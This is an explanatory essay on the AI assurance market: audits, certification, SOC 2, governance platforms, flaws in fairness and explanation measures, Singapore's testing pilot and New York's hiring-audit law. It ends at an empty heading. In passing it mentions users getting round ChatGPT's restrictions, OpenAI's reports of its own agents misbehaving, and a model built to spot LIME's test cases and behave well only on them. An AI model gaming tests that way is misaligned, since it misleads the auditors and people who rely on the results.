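# AI assurance: how concern about AI risk became a market, and how mature that market is

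## What AI assurance is and how it grew out of AI ethics

AI assurance is the work of assessing how far an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust, and reporting the findings to others. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this work into measuring (gathering data on how a system behaves), evaluating (judging its risks, ideally against agreed benchmarks) and communicating (through a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate). The term comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before it was applied to AI.

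The sellers of assurance include specialist start-ups, accounting and consulting firms, non-profit research groups and even AI developers themselves. Most customers are companies that want to sell or use AI and have to convince someone else, such as a buyer or a regulator, that this is safe. There is a related market for risk-control products, which are software or services that reduce or manage AI risk, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers from a chatbot. Vendors often sell these together with assurance, so the two are easy to confuse. Assurance gives outsiders information about risk, and an honest audit can do that very well without reducing the risk at all. A filter that does reduce risk may still give outsiders no reason to believe so.

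Both trades are young. Public worry about AI came first, then statements of ethical principle, then frameworks and laws, then products, though not always in that order.

### Who vouches for whom

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that ranks job applicants. It has no staff who could examine the software, and the vendor would probably not let them, so the hospital relies on others to check the vendor. The vendor claims that it manages its AI according to a published standard. An assessor reviews the vendor's records, interviews its staff and compares the findings with the standard's requirements. A certification body, usually the assessor's employer, reviews the findings and issues a certificate. An accreditation body (in Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS) has already checked that the certification body is competent and impartial. The hospital sees the certificate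 and signs the contract.

Parts of this chain are very new. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

The terms for the links come from another international standard, ISO/IEC 17000. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains them. Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a tester might feed the ranking software a thousand applications and record what share of the men and of the women it puts forward, without judging whether the result is acceptable. An audit is a systematic, independent and documented process of collecting evidence and judging how far it meets stated requirements.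 Attestation comes afterwards, when somebody reviews the evidence and issues a statement that the product or organisation meets the requirements. This statement is called a declaration of conformity if the supplier issues it about its own product, and certification if an independent body issues it. Accreditation is a formal attestation that a certifier or laboratory is competent to do a specific job.

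First-party work is what a company does on itself, second-party work is what a customer does on its supplier, and third-party work comes from a body that is neither. In a presentation on secure software, NIST notes that the third party has no stake in the sale but does have a financial stake in the assessment. Usage is looser in AI research. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" for any individual outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include someone else at the same company.

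Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would do little damage, where the law punishes suppliers of bad products, or where someone can pull those products off the market. Software that screens job applicants fits the first condition poorly, and whether it fits the other two depends on the country.

Even if every link in this chain is sound, the hospital can still be misled. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not of the heating element is no use to someone who wants to know whether the pot is safe. Similarly, the hospital's certificate covers how the vendor runs its processes, and the software might still rank women lower. The certificate can also go out of date, since the vendor may swap in a new model next month. The remedy is called surveillance, which means repeating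 the assessment at intervals so that the statement stays valid. Accreditation bodies, at the top of the chain, declare their own compliance with the standard for accreditors, with some checking by their peers, so the system still depends on self-declaration, which it exists to replace.

American software buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report, which is the accountants' version of the chain. A licensed accounting firm examines a service company's controls, such as who can access customer data or how the company would recover from an outage, under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An examination may cover only some of them. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) distinguishes a Type 1 report, which covers management's description of the system and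 the design of the controls, from a Type 2 report, which also covers whether the controls worked in operation. The report contains the accountant's opinion and the detail behind it, including, as KPMG notes, any deviations from the intended design. The company may show the report to customers or regulators but may not circulate it freely. Because the report gives an opinion and not a certificate, no company is strictly "SOC 2 certified", although many company websites use the phrase. The AICPA wrote the criteria for services that handle data, so a company with a biased ranking model can still receive a clean report.

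People in the field disagree about where an audit ends and assurance begins. Kim and colleagues treat an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to find what is wrong. Assurance, for them, also covers the process that produced the system, continues throughout its life, and involves working with the developers to improve it. They prefer assurance partly because audits have so rarely led to anyone being held accountable. But helping developers can compromise an assessor's objectivity, a problem accountants know well. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of a firm that sells AI assessments, warns that an evaluator who helped design the controls under review can hardly judge them objectively. Much the same problem arises when an assessor returns each year to inspect the results of last year's advice.

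### From alarms to principles

The concerns that led to AI assurance emerged over several years. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of risk scores that American courts used to predict reoffending. It found that the software had wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The software's maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. The dispute was an early sign that people who agreed a system should be fair could still disagree about how to test it. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, published the same year, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described automated personality tests that shut applicants out of jobs. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

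OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that got round its restrictions. The worry in 2026 is agents, AI systems that act on computers by themselves. By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Each new kind of system has been harder to assess. A statistician can compare risk scores across groups. A chatbot is harder to test because it can produce any text and its users may be trying to break it, and an agent may also do damage on somebody else's computer.

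Organisations responded to the early warnings by writing ethical principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed AI ethics guidelines and found 84 documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18. They coded the texts by hand and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

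The survey found no documents from individual African or South American countries. But according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, the researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so they could not have counted a guideline published only in Spanish or Portuguese.

The guidelines shared headings but often disagreed about what they meant. Under transparency, some issuers wanted companies to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose how they used data, the system's limitations or even the money invested in it. Jobin and colleagues also found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits, while mostly the private sector suggested technical solutions. Both audits and technical solutions later became products.

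Criticism followed almost at once. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed the group's guidelines as "ethics washing", a show of ethics that serves to delay regulation. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made a more careful argument by comparing AI development with medicine. Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, and he argued that they have some effect in medicine because it has four things that AI development lacks.

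- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. A developer's first duty is to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, with detailed accounts of what a good doctor does, many of which it revised after scandals.
- It has tried methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing.
- It has sanctions. A doctor can lose the right to practise, whereas expulsion from a computing society does not stop anyone writing software.

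Without these, Mittelstadt thought, a word like "fair" lets people with opposed views endorse the same principles, and their disagreement emerges only when somebody has to build something. Signing requires nothing of a company and improves its reputation immediately. He cited a study that found the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a wider meta-analysis that found codes reduce misconduct only where organisations embed and enforce them. He feared that principles would provide "false assurances of ethical or trustworthy AI". His proposed remedies included licences for developers of high-risk systems and independent ethical auditing.

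The best defence of the principles is the modest claim that they gave later frameworks their vocabulary. The UK government's five principles for regulators, from 2023, offer some support for this. They are safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision, and most of them could have come from the 2019 survey. The government describes the principles as the "what" and assurance as the "how", which gives the earlier work a definite role. Still, shared words are weak evidence of influence, because discrimination and privacy law had used many of them for decades. Even if the claim is right, Mittelstadt's main point holds, because a vocabulary does not provide a test.

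He predicted that stronger legal and professional accountability was unlikely in the near term. The first laws came within a few years, but professional accountability has developed much more slowly. *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of whether to make AI assurance a profession, still found the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

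In May 2019, 42 countries adopted the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. They are not binding, but they matter because governments endorsed them and because the OECD supplied a working definition of an AI system that legislators and researchers, including Kim and colleagues, have since adopted.

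NIST offered more practical guidance in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The vendor of the ranking software would apply its four functions roughly as follows. Under *govern*, the vendor decides who is accountable for the software and writes policies for staff to follow. Under *map*, it records what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, for instance that the model learns to prefer the kind of person the client has hired before. Under *measure*, it chooses metrics and runs tests, such as the comparison of men and women, and repeats them after release. Under *manage*, it ranks the risks, deals with the worst, and prepares to withdraw the software if necessary. Governing continues throughout the other three functions, and an organisation repeats the functions as the system changes.

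NIST also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Several clearly come from the ethics documents, namely that the system should be safe, secure, accountable and transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair. NIST added that the system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it should work, which the ethics documents had mostly skipped. NIST deliberately set no thresholds. Each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, which makes the framework adaptable but gives assessors no basis for failing anyone. Kim and colleagues class the framework among the tools that organisations mainly use internally.

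Firmer rules and standards were arriving around the same time. In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard followed in December 2023, and the EU AI Act, the first broad AI law in a major market, entered into force in August 2024. In September 2026, the largest American AI companies signed a White House accord under which they are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, though, as Desai complains, its drafters did not define who qualifies.

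Two of the early concerns, hiring bias and chatbots, went through all the stages. The principle for hiring bias is the Toronto Declaration of 2018, in which Amnesty International and Access Now applied the right to non-discrimination to machine learning. The principle for chatbots is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, whose signatory governments recommended safety testing for the most capable models. The chatbot framework is the generative AI profile that NIST added to its framework in July 2024, and the product is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that developers use to constrain a chatbot's conversations.

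| Stage | Hiring bias | Time since alarm | Misuse of chatbots | Time since alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 2016, O'Neil's book | – | November 2022, release of ChatGPT | – |
| Principle | 2018, Toronto Declaration | 2 years | November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | 1 year |
| Framework or law | 2021, New York City's audit law | 5 years | July 2024, NIST's generative AI profile | 20 months |
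| Product | 2023, bias audits that employers buy to comply with the law | 7 years | April 2023, NeMo Guardrails | 5 months |

In hiring, regular trade in audits began only after a law gave employers a reason to buy them. With chatbots, the danger was visible to every customer, and filters came out before governments had settled on a principle, let alone a framework. The first buyers therefore had no agreed criterion for judging whether a filter was any good. The sequence depends partly on the starting points chosen. Some hiring vendors commissioned audits before any law required them, and a well-known 2018 report on malicious uses of AI was among the 84 documents in the survey, so the principle against misuse arguably came years before the chatbots. I think the contrast still holds, because it does not depend on exact dates.

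### Five questions about maturity

Market size is a poor guide to whether buyers get what they pay for. Five questions are more useful, and they apply to audits, certificates and filters.

AI assurance depends on agreed standards, and the UK government's guide uses the example of a bias audit to show how many are needed. Assessors need a shared meaning for "bias", a method for measuring it, a view of what processes the company should have, and some idea of how much bias is acceptable. The guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A year and a half later, officials wrote in the UK government's roadmap that it was still unclear which standards AI systems, and the firms that assess them, should meet.

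Even a perfect standard needs valid tests, meaning tests that measure what they claim to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such tests notoriously difficult to construct for AI, and adds that assessors cannot easily foresee how people will use or misuse a system. The thousand applications in the hospital example might be invented and tidier than real ones, and the software might treat them even-handedly without doing the same for real applications.

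Assessors have to be both competent and independent. British providers told the government that they struggle to find staff who combine knowledge of machine learning, law and governance. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* notes that many assessor organisations are small and so can easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate. Desai wants assessors to disclose such ties before work starts and to submit to outside quality review. Her own firm is accredited and would benefit from stricter entry rules, so there is reason to read her with some care, though little reason to think she is wrong.

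The fourth question is access to evidence. Depending on the job, an assessor may need anything from a few policy documents to the inner workings of the model, and companies worry that sharing these will compromise trade secrets and security. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that developers, who have the most access to their own systems, are also the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain. But members of the public in its focus groups said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out that giving outsiders access helps only if they can turn what they see into findings.

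Finally, accountants who do assurance work badly can face some consequences. The AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page has a notice about allegations against a vendor of SOC services. In it, the institute promises to act against any member who broke professional standards or avoided peer review, and to help the state boards that deal with unlicensed practitioners. In most places, an AI auditor who is not also an accountant has no licence that could be revoked for poor work.

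## Governance platforms and the fairness measures built into them

A governance platform is software in which an organisation lists its AI systems, scores their risks, matches them to laws and standards, and stores evidence that it has dealt with the risks. Some of its technical parts come from free toolkits. In September 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, an open-source library for measuring and reducing bias in models, and announced a paid cloud service at the same time (IBM, 2018). According to Biometric Update's *IBM launches real-time algorithmic bias detection tools*, the library was for academics, researchers and data scientists, while the service analysed how algorithms reached decisions, detected bias and recommended changes. Customers of the service paid largely for convenience, including dashboards that compliance staff could read without technical training.

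Governments published toolkits too. In 2022 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) introduced AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies can run on their own models. *Risky Analysis*, a review by Kaye and Dixon (2023) for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reports that the pilot version included IBM's library.

Commercial platforms combine tests of this kind with the record-keeping software that large companies already used for compliance. IBM sells watsonx.governance as a bundle of three products, which evaluate models, keep factsheets about them and manage risk records. Its competitors include Credo AI, Holistic AI and OneTrust, all among the 13 vendors in *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) by Gartner, a research and advisory company. Gartner expects customers to spend $492 million on such platforms in 2026. Holistic AI quotes Gartner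 as finding more than 100 vendors in the market but few products that meet the needs of large organisations.

### What a platform does

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example buys the ranking software after all and manages it through a governance platform. The work starts with an inventory. Somebody in personnel fills in a form with the software's name, owner and purpose, or the platform searches for AI automatically. Holistic AI offers continuous scans of cloud environments and code repositories for undocumented models and agents. Scanning improves on waiting for a form because it can find systems nobody has reported, but it doesn't show how a system treats applicants, and it may miss a model that runs on the supplier's own servers.

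Risk scoring typically relies on a questionnaire about whether the software affects anyone's job, whether it uses personal data, and whether a person reviews the results. The platform converts the answers into a score, and a high score means that more people have to approve the system. If a personnel manager writes that recruiters review every ranking of applicants, the score falls, even if the recruiters read only the first page.

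The platform then maps the system to the rules that apply to it. In Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), an analyst advises buyers to look for support for the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The hospital gets a list of tasks, such as naming an accountable manager or describing the data, and can often use one document to satisfy several rules. This saves a lot of clerical work, but someone still has to judge the quality of the document.

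As staff finish these tasks, the platform collects the evidence: policies, approvals, test reports and a dated log of who did what. An auditor can use the log to confirm that a manager approved the software in March, but not to judge whether the approval was justified.

Some platforms also apply policies while a system is running. The hospital might get an alert when the share of women near the top of the rankings drops, or the platform might stop staff from pasting patient records into a chatbot. This blocking overlaps with the runtime filters that other vendors sell. OneTrust (2026) describes the whole market as moving from static reviews to runtime controls.

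Of these steps, only the runtime checks monitor how the system behaves. The inventory, score, mapping and evidence file mostly organise what staff have reported, unless someone has also tested the model and added the results to the file. Some platforms can run such tests themselves. According to IBM's *Evaluation metrics*, watsonx.governance can measure a model's accuracy, its drift (how far its data or performance has moved since training) and ten kinds of fairness. But for live generative AI, the fairness metrics work only where the model sorts text into categories, so they would not detect bias in a chatbot's free-form answers.

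Even these tests depend on people's choices. According to IBM's *Fairness evaluations*, the customer decides which outcome counts as favourable, which groups to compare, how large a gap to accept and how many cases to require before the test runs.

Testing plays a small part in how the market compares products. Gartner scored the vendors on 13 capabilities, including a registry of AI systems, workflow and approvals, evidence collection, an audit trail and a business-friendly user experience. None is named for testing models, although a broader capability such as compliance risk management may include some testing. A hospital that picks the top-ranked product may therefore learn little about whether the product's fairness tests are valid.

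### The four-fifths rule

A fairness measure usually called "disparate impact" appears in both toolkits and platforms. It is the share of one group that gets a favourable result, divided by the share of another group that does. The usual pass mark is 0.8, which comes from American hiring guidelines of 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages some group.

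The ratio is unreliable when the numbers are small. If the hospital interviews 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75, which fails, although interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. With seven interviews to divide between two groups of ten, every possible result fails, because the most even split is three and four.

With large numbers, the opposite error can occur. Suppose a national employer selects 3,000 of 10,000 women and 3,700 of 10,000 men. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.37 = 0.81, which passes. But if the software were equally likely to select women and men, their selection rates would differ by no more than about 1.3 percentage points 95% of the time. The actual gap is seven points, more than ten standard errors, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

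Under the regulation, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Software that checks only the 0.8 threshold omits these qualifications. Kaye and Dixon also cite the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, who in June 2023 described the rule as a check that investigators use at the start of a case and warned employers against relying on it alone.

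A system can also pass a fairness test for each group separately but fail it for people who belong to two of the groups. Researchers call this "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the software selects 50 white women, 50 black men, 30 white men and 30 black women. The selection rate is 40% for both men and women, and for both black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1. But black women are selected at only 60% of the rate of white women.

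The 0.8 threshold has no particular authority outside hiring. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments*, a guide to the company's tool for building models automatically, gives 80% as the default threshold and illustrates it with insurance. If an insurer approves 80% of men's claims and 60% of women's, the ratio is 0.75, and the model counts as biased under the guide's threshold. The model may well be biased, but the ratio doesn't reflect whether the claims were valid, just as in hiring it doesn't reflect the applicants' qualifications. When the tool is correcting bias, the guide treats anything from 0.9 to 1.11 as acceptable, so a model that passes the first test can still fail the second.

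The instructions can be misleading. In an example from IBM, a group with favourable outcomes 70% of the time fails an 80% threshold, but IBM doesn't give the other group's rate. If the threshold applies to the ratio of the two groups' rates, the first group fails only when the other group's rate is above 87.5%.

### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why a model produced a particular result. They became popular partly because they work with any type of model, including ones too complicated to follow directly.

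SHAP adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for dividing the winnings of a game among the members of a team. It treats the model's inputs as the team members. Suppose the ranking software uses only experience and a test result, and gives an average applicant 50 points and a certain nurse 90. Someone who knew only the nurse's experience would expect her to score 60, and someone who knew only her test result would expect 70. Her experience adds 10 points if it is considered first (from 50 to 60) and 20 if it is considered second (from 70 to 90), so SHAP credits it with the average, 15. Her test result adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, for an average of 25. The two averages add up to the 40-point difference between the nurse and the average applicant.

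The calculation is sound, but its result depends on what the analyst counts as a player. If the software also used a second test that nearly duplicated the first, the two might share the credit, making each look less important. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million combinations, so SHAP-based tools often work from a sample. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey of data scientists who used these tools. Many could not accurately describe what the values represented, and some of them trusted the tools anyway because they were popular.

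LIME, which dates from 2016, makes small random changes to a single case. It might create several thousand imaginary nurses who resemble the real one, have the model score them all, and fit a simple formula to the scores, giving most weight to the closest matches. The formula serves as the explanation. Because the changes are random, a second run on the same nurse can give a different explanation. The formula may also fit badly where the model's behaviour is complicated, which is where people most want an explanation. A dishonest developer can also build a model that recognises the artificial cases and behaves well on them.

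SHAP and LIME can still help a developer find faults. If SHAP gives a lot of weight to the name of a women's college, that is worth investigating even if the exact figure is wrong. Presenting the figure in a compliance file as the reason for a decision is more harmful. According to IBM's *Configuring explainability*, customers who set up explanations by hand must choose SHAP or LIME for individual decisions, and can use either to explain the model as a whole. IBM also supplies a stability score from 0 to 1 that compares each new whole-model explanation with a baseline. An explanation can score highly and still be wrong, because the score measures only how little it has changed.

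### The World Privacy Forum's review

Kaye and Dixon wanted to know whether governments and international bodies were recommending measures that researchers had already criticised. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the work began in late April 2023, and it finished that October. She and Dixon reviewed more than 30 documents, catalogues and pieces of software, and kept the 18 that fully met their definition of an AI governance tool. They defined it as a tool that maps, measures or manages AI systems and their risks in a way that puts trustworthy AI into practice, which is broad enough to include Chile's standard terms for buying AI. They chose a limited selection from different regions rather than a random sample, so their percentage describes only these 18 tools.

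The review flagged a tool if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated SHAP, LIME or a fairness measure based on the four-fifths rule. It counted the software packages AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and BlackBoxAuditing as measures based on that rule. Seven of the 18 tools (38.9%) met the criterion, which the review reports as "more than 38%".

| Publisher | Flagged tool | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
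| Chile's procurement agency | Standard terms for AI projects | Mentions LIME as a possible explanation method |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Data science handbook | Covers Shapley values, including in a detailed workbook |
| India's NITI Aayog, a government think tank | Responsible AI document | Mentions SHAP and LIME |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Fairness assessment method | Refers to the four-fifths rule, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas; a related document suggests SHAP or LIME but warns that they may introduce bias |
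| Singapore's IMDA | AI Verify | Runs SHAP as a plug-in; the 2022 package also included AI Fairness 360 |
| US Government Accountability Office | Accountability framework | Mentions AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
| OECD | Catalogue of tools and metrics | Lists 15 entries that use the criticised measures |

The criterion is very loose. The American framework counts as faulty because it names IBM's library, although the reviewers object to only one of the library's many methods. Only one of the 18 tools names the four-fifths rule directly. Excluding the Chilean, Indian and American documents, which merely mention a measure, leaves at most four faulty tools, or 22%. However, the OECD's catalogue counts as a single tool despite its 15 entries (12 in the main text of the review). Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reported that more than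 a third of the tools had "critical flaws", a considerably stronger claim than the evidence supports.

The review is more convincing on how a measure spreads. American officials wrote a rule of thumb for hiring in 1978. Computer scientists turned it into a formula in 2015, IBM included the formula in a free software library, and Singapore's government added the library to its own software, AI Verify. Kaye told Hendrix that AI Verify had at some point incorporated IBM's "disparate impact remover", an algorithm that alters data to make groups look more alike. Few people using the software would have had any reason to read the 1978 guidelines. The OECD's catalogue did not provide a check either. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that she agreed with the concerns, but that the OECD could not vet every entry and endorsed none of them.

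None of the seven flagged tools is a commercial platform, so the 38% figure doesn't show how common the fault is among commercial products. Commercial products do use these measures, though. Besides IBM's products, DataRobot applies the four-fifths threshold, and Arthur, which sells model-monitoring software, has offered both LIME and SHAP. All three companies would fail Kaye and Dixon's test. That result is harsh for DataRobot, because its example concerns hiring, the purpose for which officials wrote the four-fifths rule. In that example the model would hire 60 of 70 men and 5 of 30 women, so the ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is about 0.2, and any sensible measure would show a problem.

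### Whether platforms improve governance

The best-known evidence for governance platforms is a Gartner survey of 360 organisations from the second quarter of 2025. Gartner reported that organisations with a platform were 3.4 times more likely to "achieve high effectiveness" in AI governance. Gartner (2025) had already published other results, apparently from the same survey. The respondents came from organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific, in every industry except IT software.

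"Achieve" is probably too strong. The earlier release mostly describes outcomes that respondents reported, which a survey of this kind cannot independently verify. Respondents who helped choose an expensive platform have a reason to think that governance has gone well since. Neither release defines high effectiveness or gives the underlying percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear. If 3.4 is a ratio of percentages, it could mean 20% against 68%. If it is a ratio of odds, which analysts often report in similar words, it could mean 40% against 69%, a much smaller difference.

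Well-run organisations may also be more likely to buy platforms. In a hypothetical group of 100 well-run and 100 badly run organisations, 80 of the well-run ones and 20 of the badly run ones buy a platform. The platforms have no effect, so 60% of the well-run organisations and 5% of the badly run ones report effective governance whether or not they bought one. Among all buyers, 49 of 100 then report effective governance, against 16 of 100 non-buyers, a ratio of about three. The well-run and badly run organisations have to differ a lot to produce this ratio, so the example doesn't show that platforms are useless, but a survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that possibility.

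In the 2025 release, organisations that had extended generative AI beyond low-risk uses and trusted users were 3.3 times more likely to report higher value from it. Gartner lists such expansion among the practices that increase value, but companies usually expand a project because it is already working. Buyers of outside governance products were 1.9 times more likely to report higher value, but they too may have bought the products because their projects were already working.

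Gartner also sells advice to both buyers and suppliers of technology, so it benefits from interest in the category. It is still plausible that platforms help, since an organisation can hardly govern systems it doesn't know it has. A more convincing study would follow similar organisations before and after some of them bought a platform, and have an outsider count the AI systems missing from each inventory.

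### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the pilot's rules (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), each application had to be in use or intended for use, the tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it, and the work had to be technical testing rather than checks of whether a company followed its own procedures. The pilot therefore provides evidence about technical testing, which governance platforms mostly leave to others.

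Each organisation first named the risks that mattered most to it, and inaccurate answers were the most common concern. Changi General Hospital, for example, had an application that summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. Its tester, SoftServe, compared the final summaries with a specialist's answers and checked the facts that the model had extracted. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guidelines to see whether they led to the same recommendation. A general score for summary quality can miss an error that makes a report useless, such as the wrong number of polyps found in a colonoscopy, because it may give every fact equal weight.

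Finding suitable test data was a major problem for 13 of the 17 organisations. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred test cases. With 300 independent cases, a tester has about a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a hundred uses, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that occurs once in ten thousand. Catching the rarer fault with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 92,000 prompts. In a guest essay in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, but that many prompts would reveal the fault only about 63% of the time.

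Most testers used one language model to grade another's answers, because human experts were too slow and expensive. The foundation considers this necessary but risky and recommends checking the automatic grades against human ones.

In the pilot, Fairly tested an application that screened job candidates. It calculated selection ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, because the combined ratios can reveal gaps that the separate ones hide. Whether Fairly found such a gap is not public. The organisers chose not to seek access to test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. The pilot is therefore informative about how testers work, but it cannot show how often they found serious faults or whether anyone fixed them.

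The pilot also did not establish whether two testers would reach the same conclusion about the same system. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants wanted standards that would lead testers to the same conclusion, and accreditation for testing firms. The pilot became a permanent programme in July 2025. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes projects that last up to three months, end in a published case study or report, and do not give participants regulatory approval. IMDA has also issued a *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, which sets out methods for testing five risks and gives guidance on how much to test and what score is good enough.

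## New York City's bias audit law

Unlike Singapore's voluntary pilot, New York City's Local Law 144 made employers buy audits. The law, passed in late 2021, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. When enforcement began in July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Academics and state officials have since examined the results, so the law is a useful early test of what happens when legislation creates demand for AI audits.

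The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) writes and enforces the detailed rules. Before adopting the final version, DCWP (2023) published two drafts and held a hearing on each. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the last draft. Hiring platforms and software vendors mostly thought the law too broad, while civil society groups thought employers would find ways round it. Much of the argument was about the words "substantially assist" in the definition of a hiring tool.

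### What the law requires

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to early screening of applicants as well as the final choice. It does not apply to searching a bank of CVs for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied for a job.

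Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples is in New York and gives the ranking software's score more weight than anything else. It has to hire an auditor, who finds the median score and works out what share of each group scored above it. (For software that accepts or rejects people, the auditor uses the share accepted.) The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share. The result, called the impact ratio, is the same measure that governance platforms compare with the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which helps catch fairness gerrymandering. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

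The median is a convenient cut-off but often the wrong one. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But if the hospital interviews only the top 50 applicants, and 40 are men and 10 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The hospital could still comply with the law by publishing the first figure.

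The data normally come from real use of the tool. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records, and an auditor with too few records may use test data, for which DCWP sets no requirements. The auditor may not guess anyone's sex or race. DCWP also sets no level of statistical significance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

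Almost anyone may do the audit. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

The employer then publishes a summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and what the tool assesses. The notice explains how to ask for an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law, but applicants have no general right to a human reviewer.

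Groves and colleagues report penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day, while the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reports a city schedule that starts at $375 per violation. The text doesn't make clear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, which could greatly change the total penalty.

Local Law 144 does not penalize employers for a bad audit result. If a hospital's hiring software recommends women at half the rate of men, the hospital can comply by publishing those rates, and can keep using the software unless another law prohibits it.

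### What the audit leaves out

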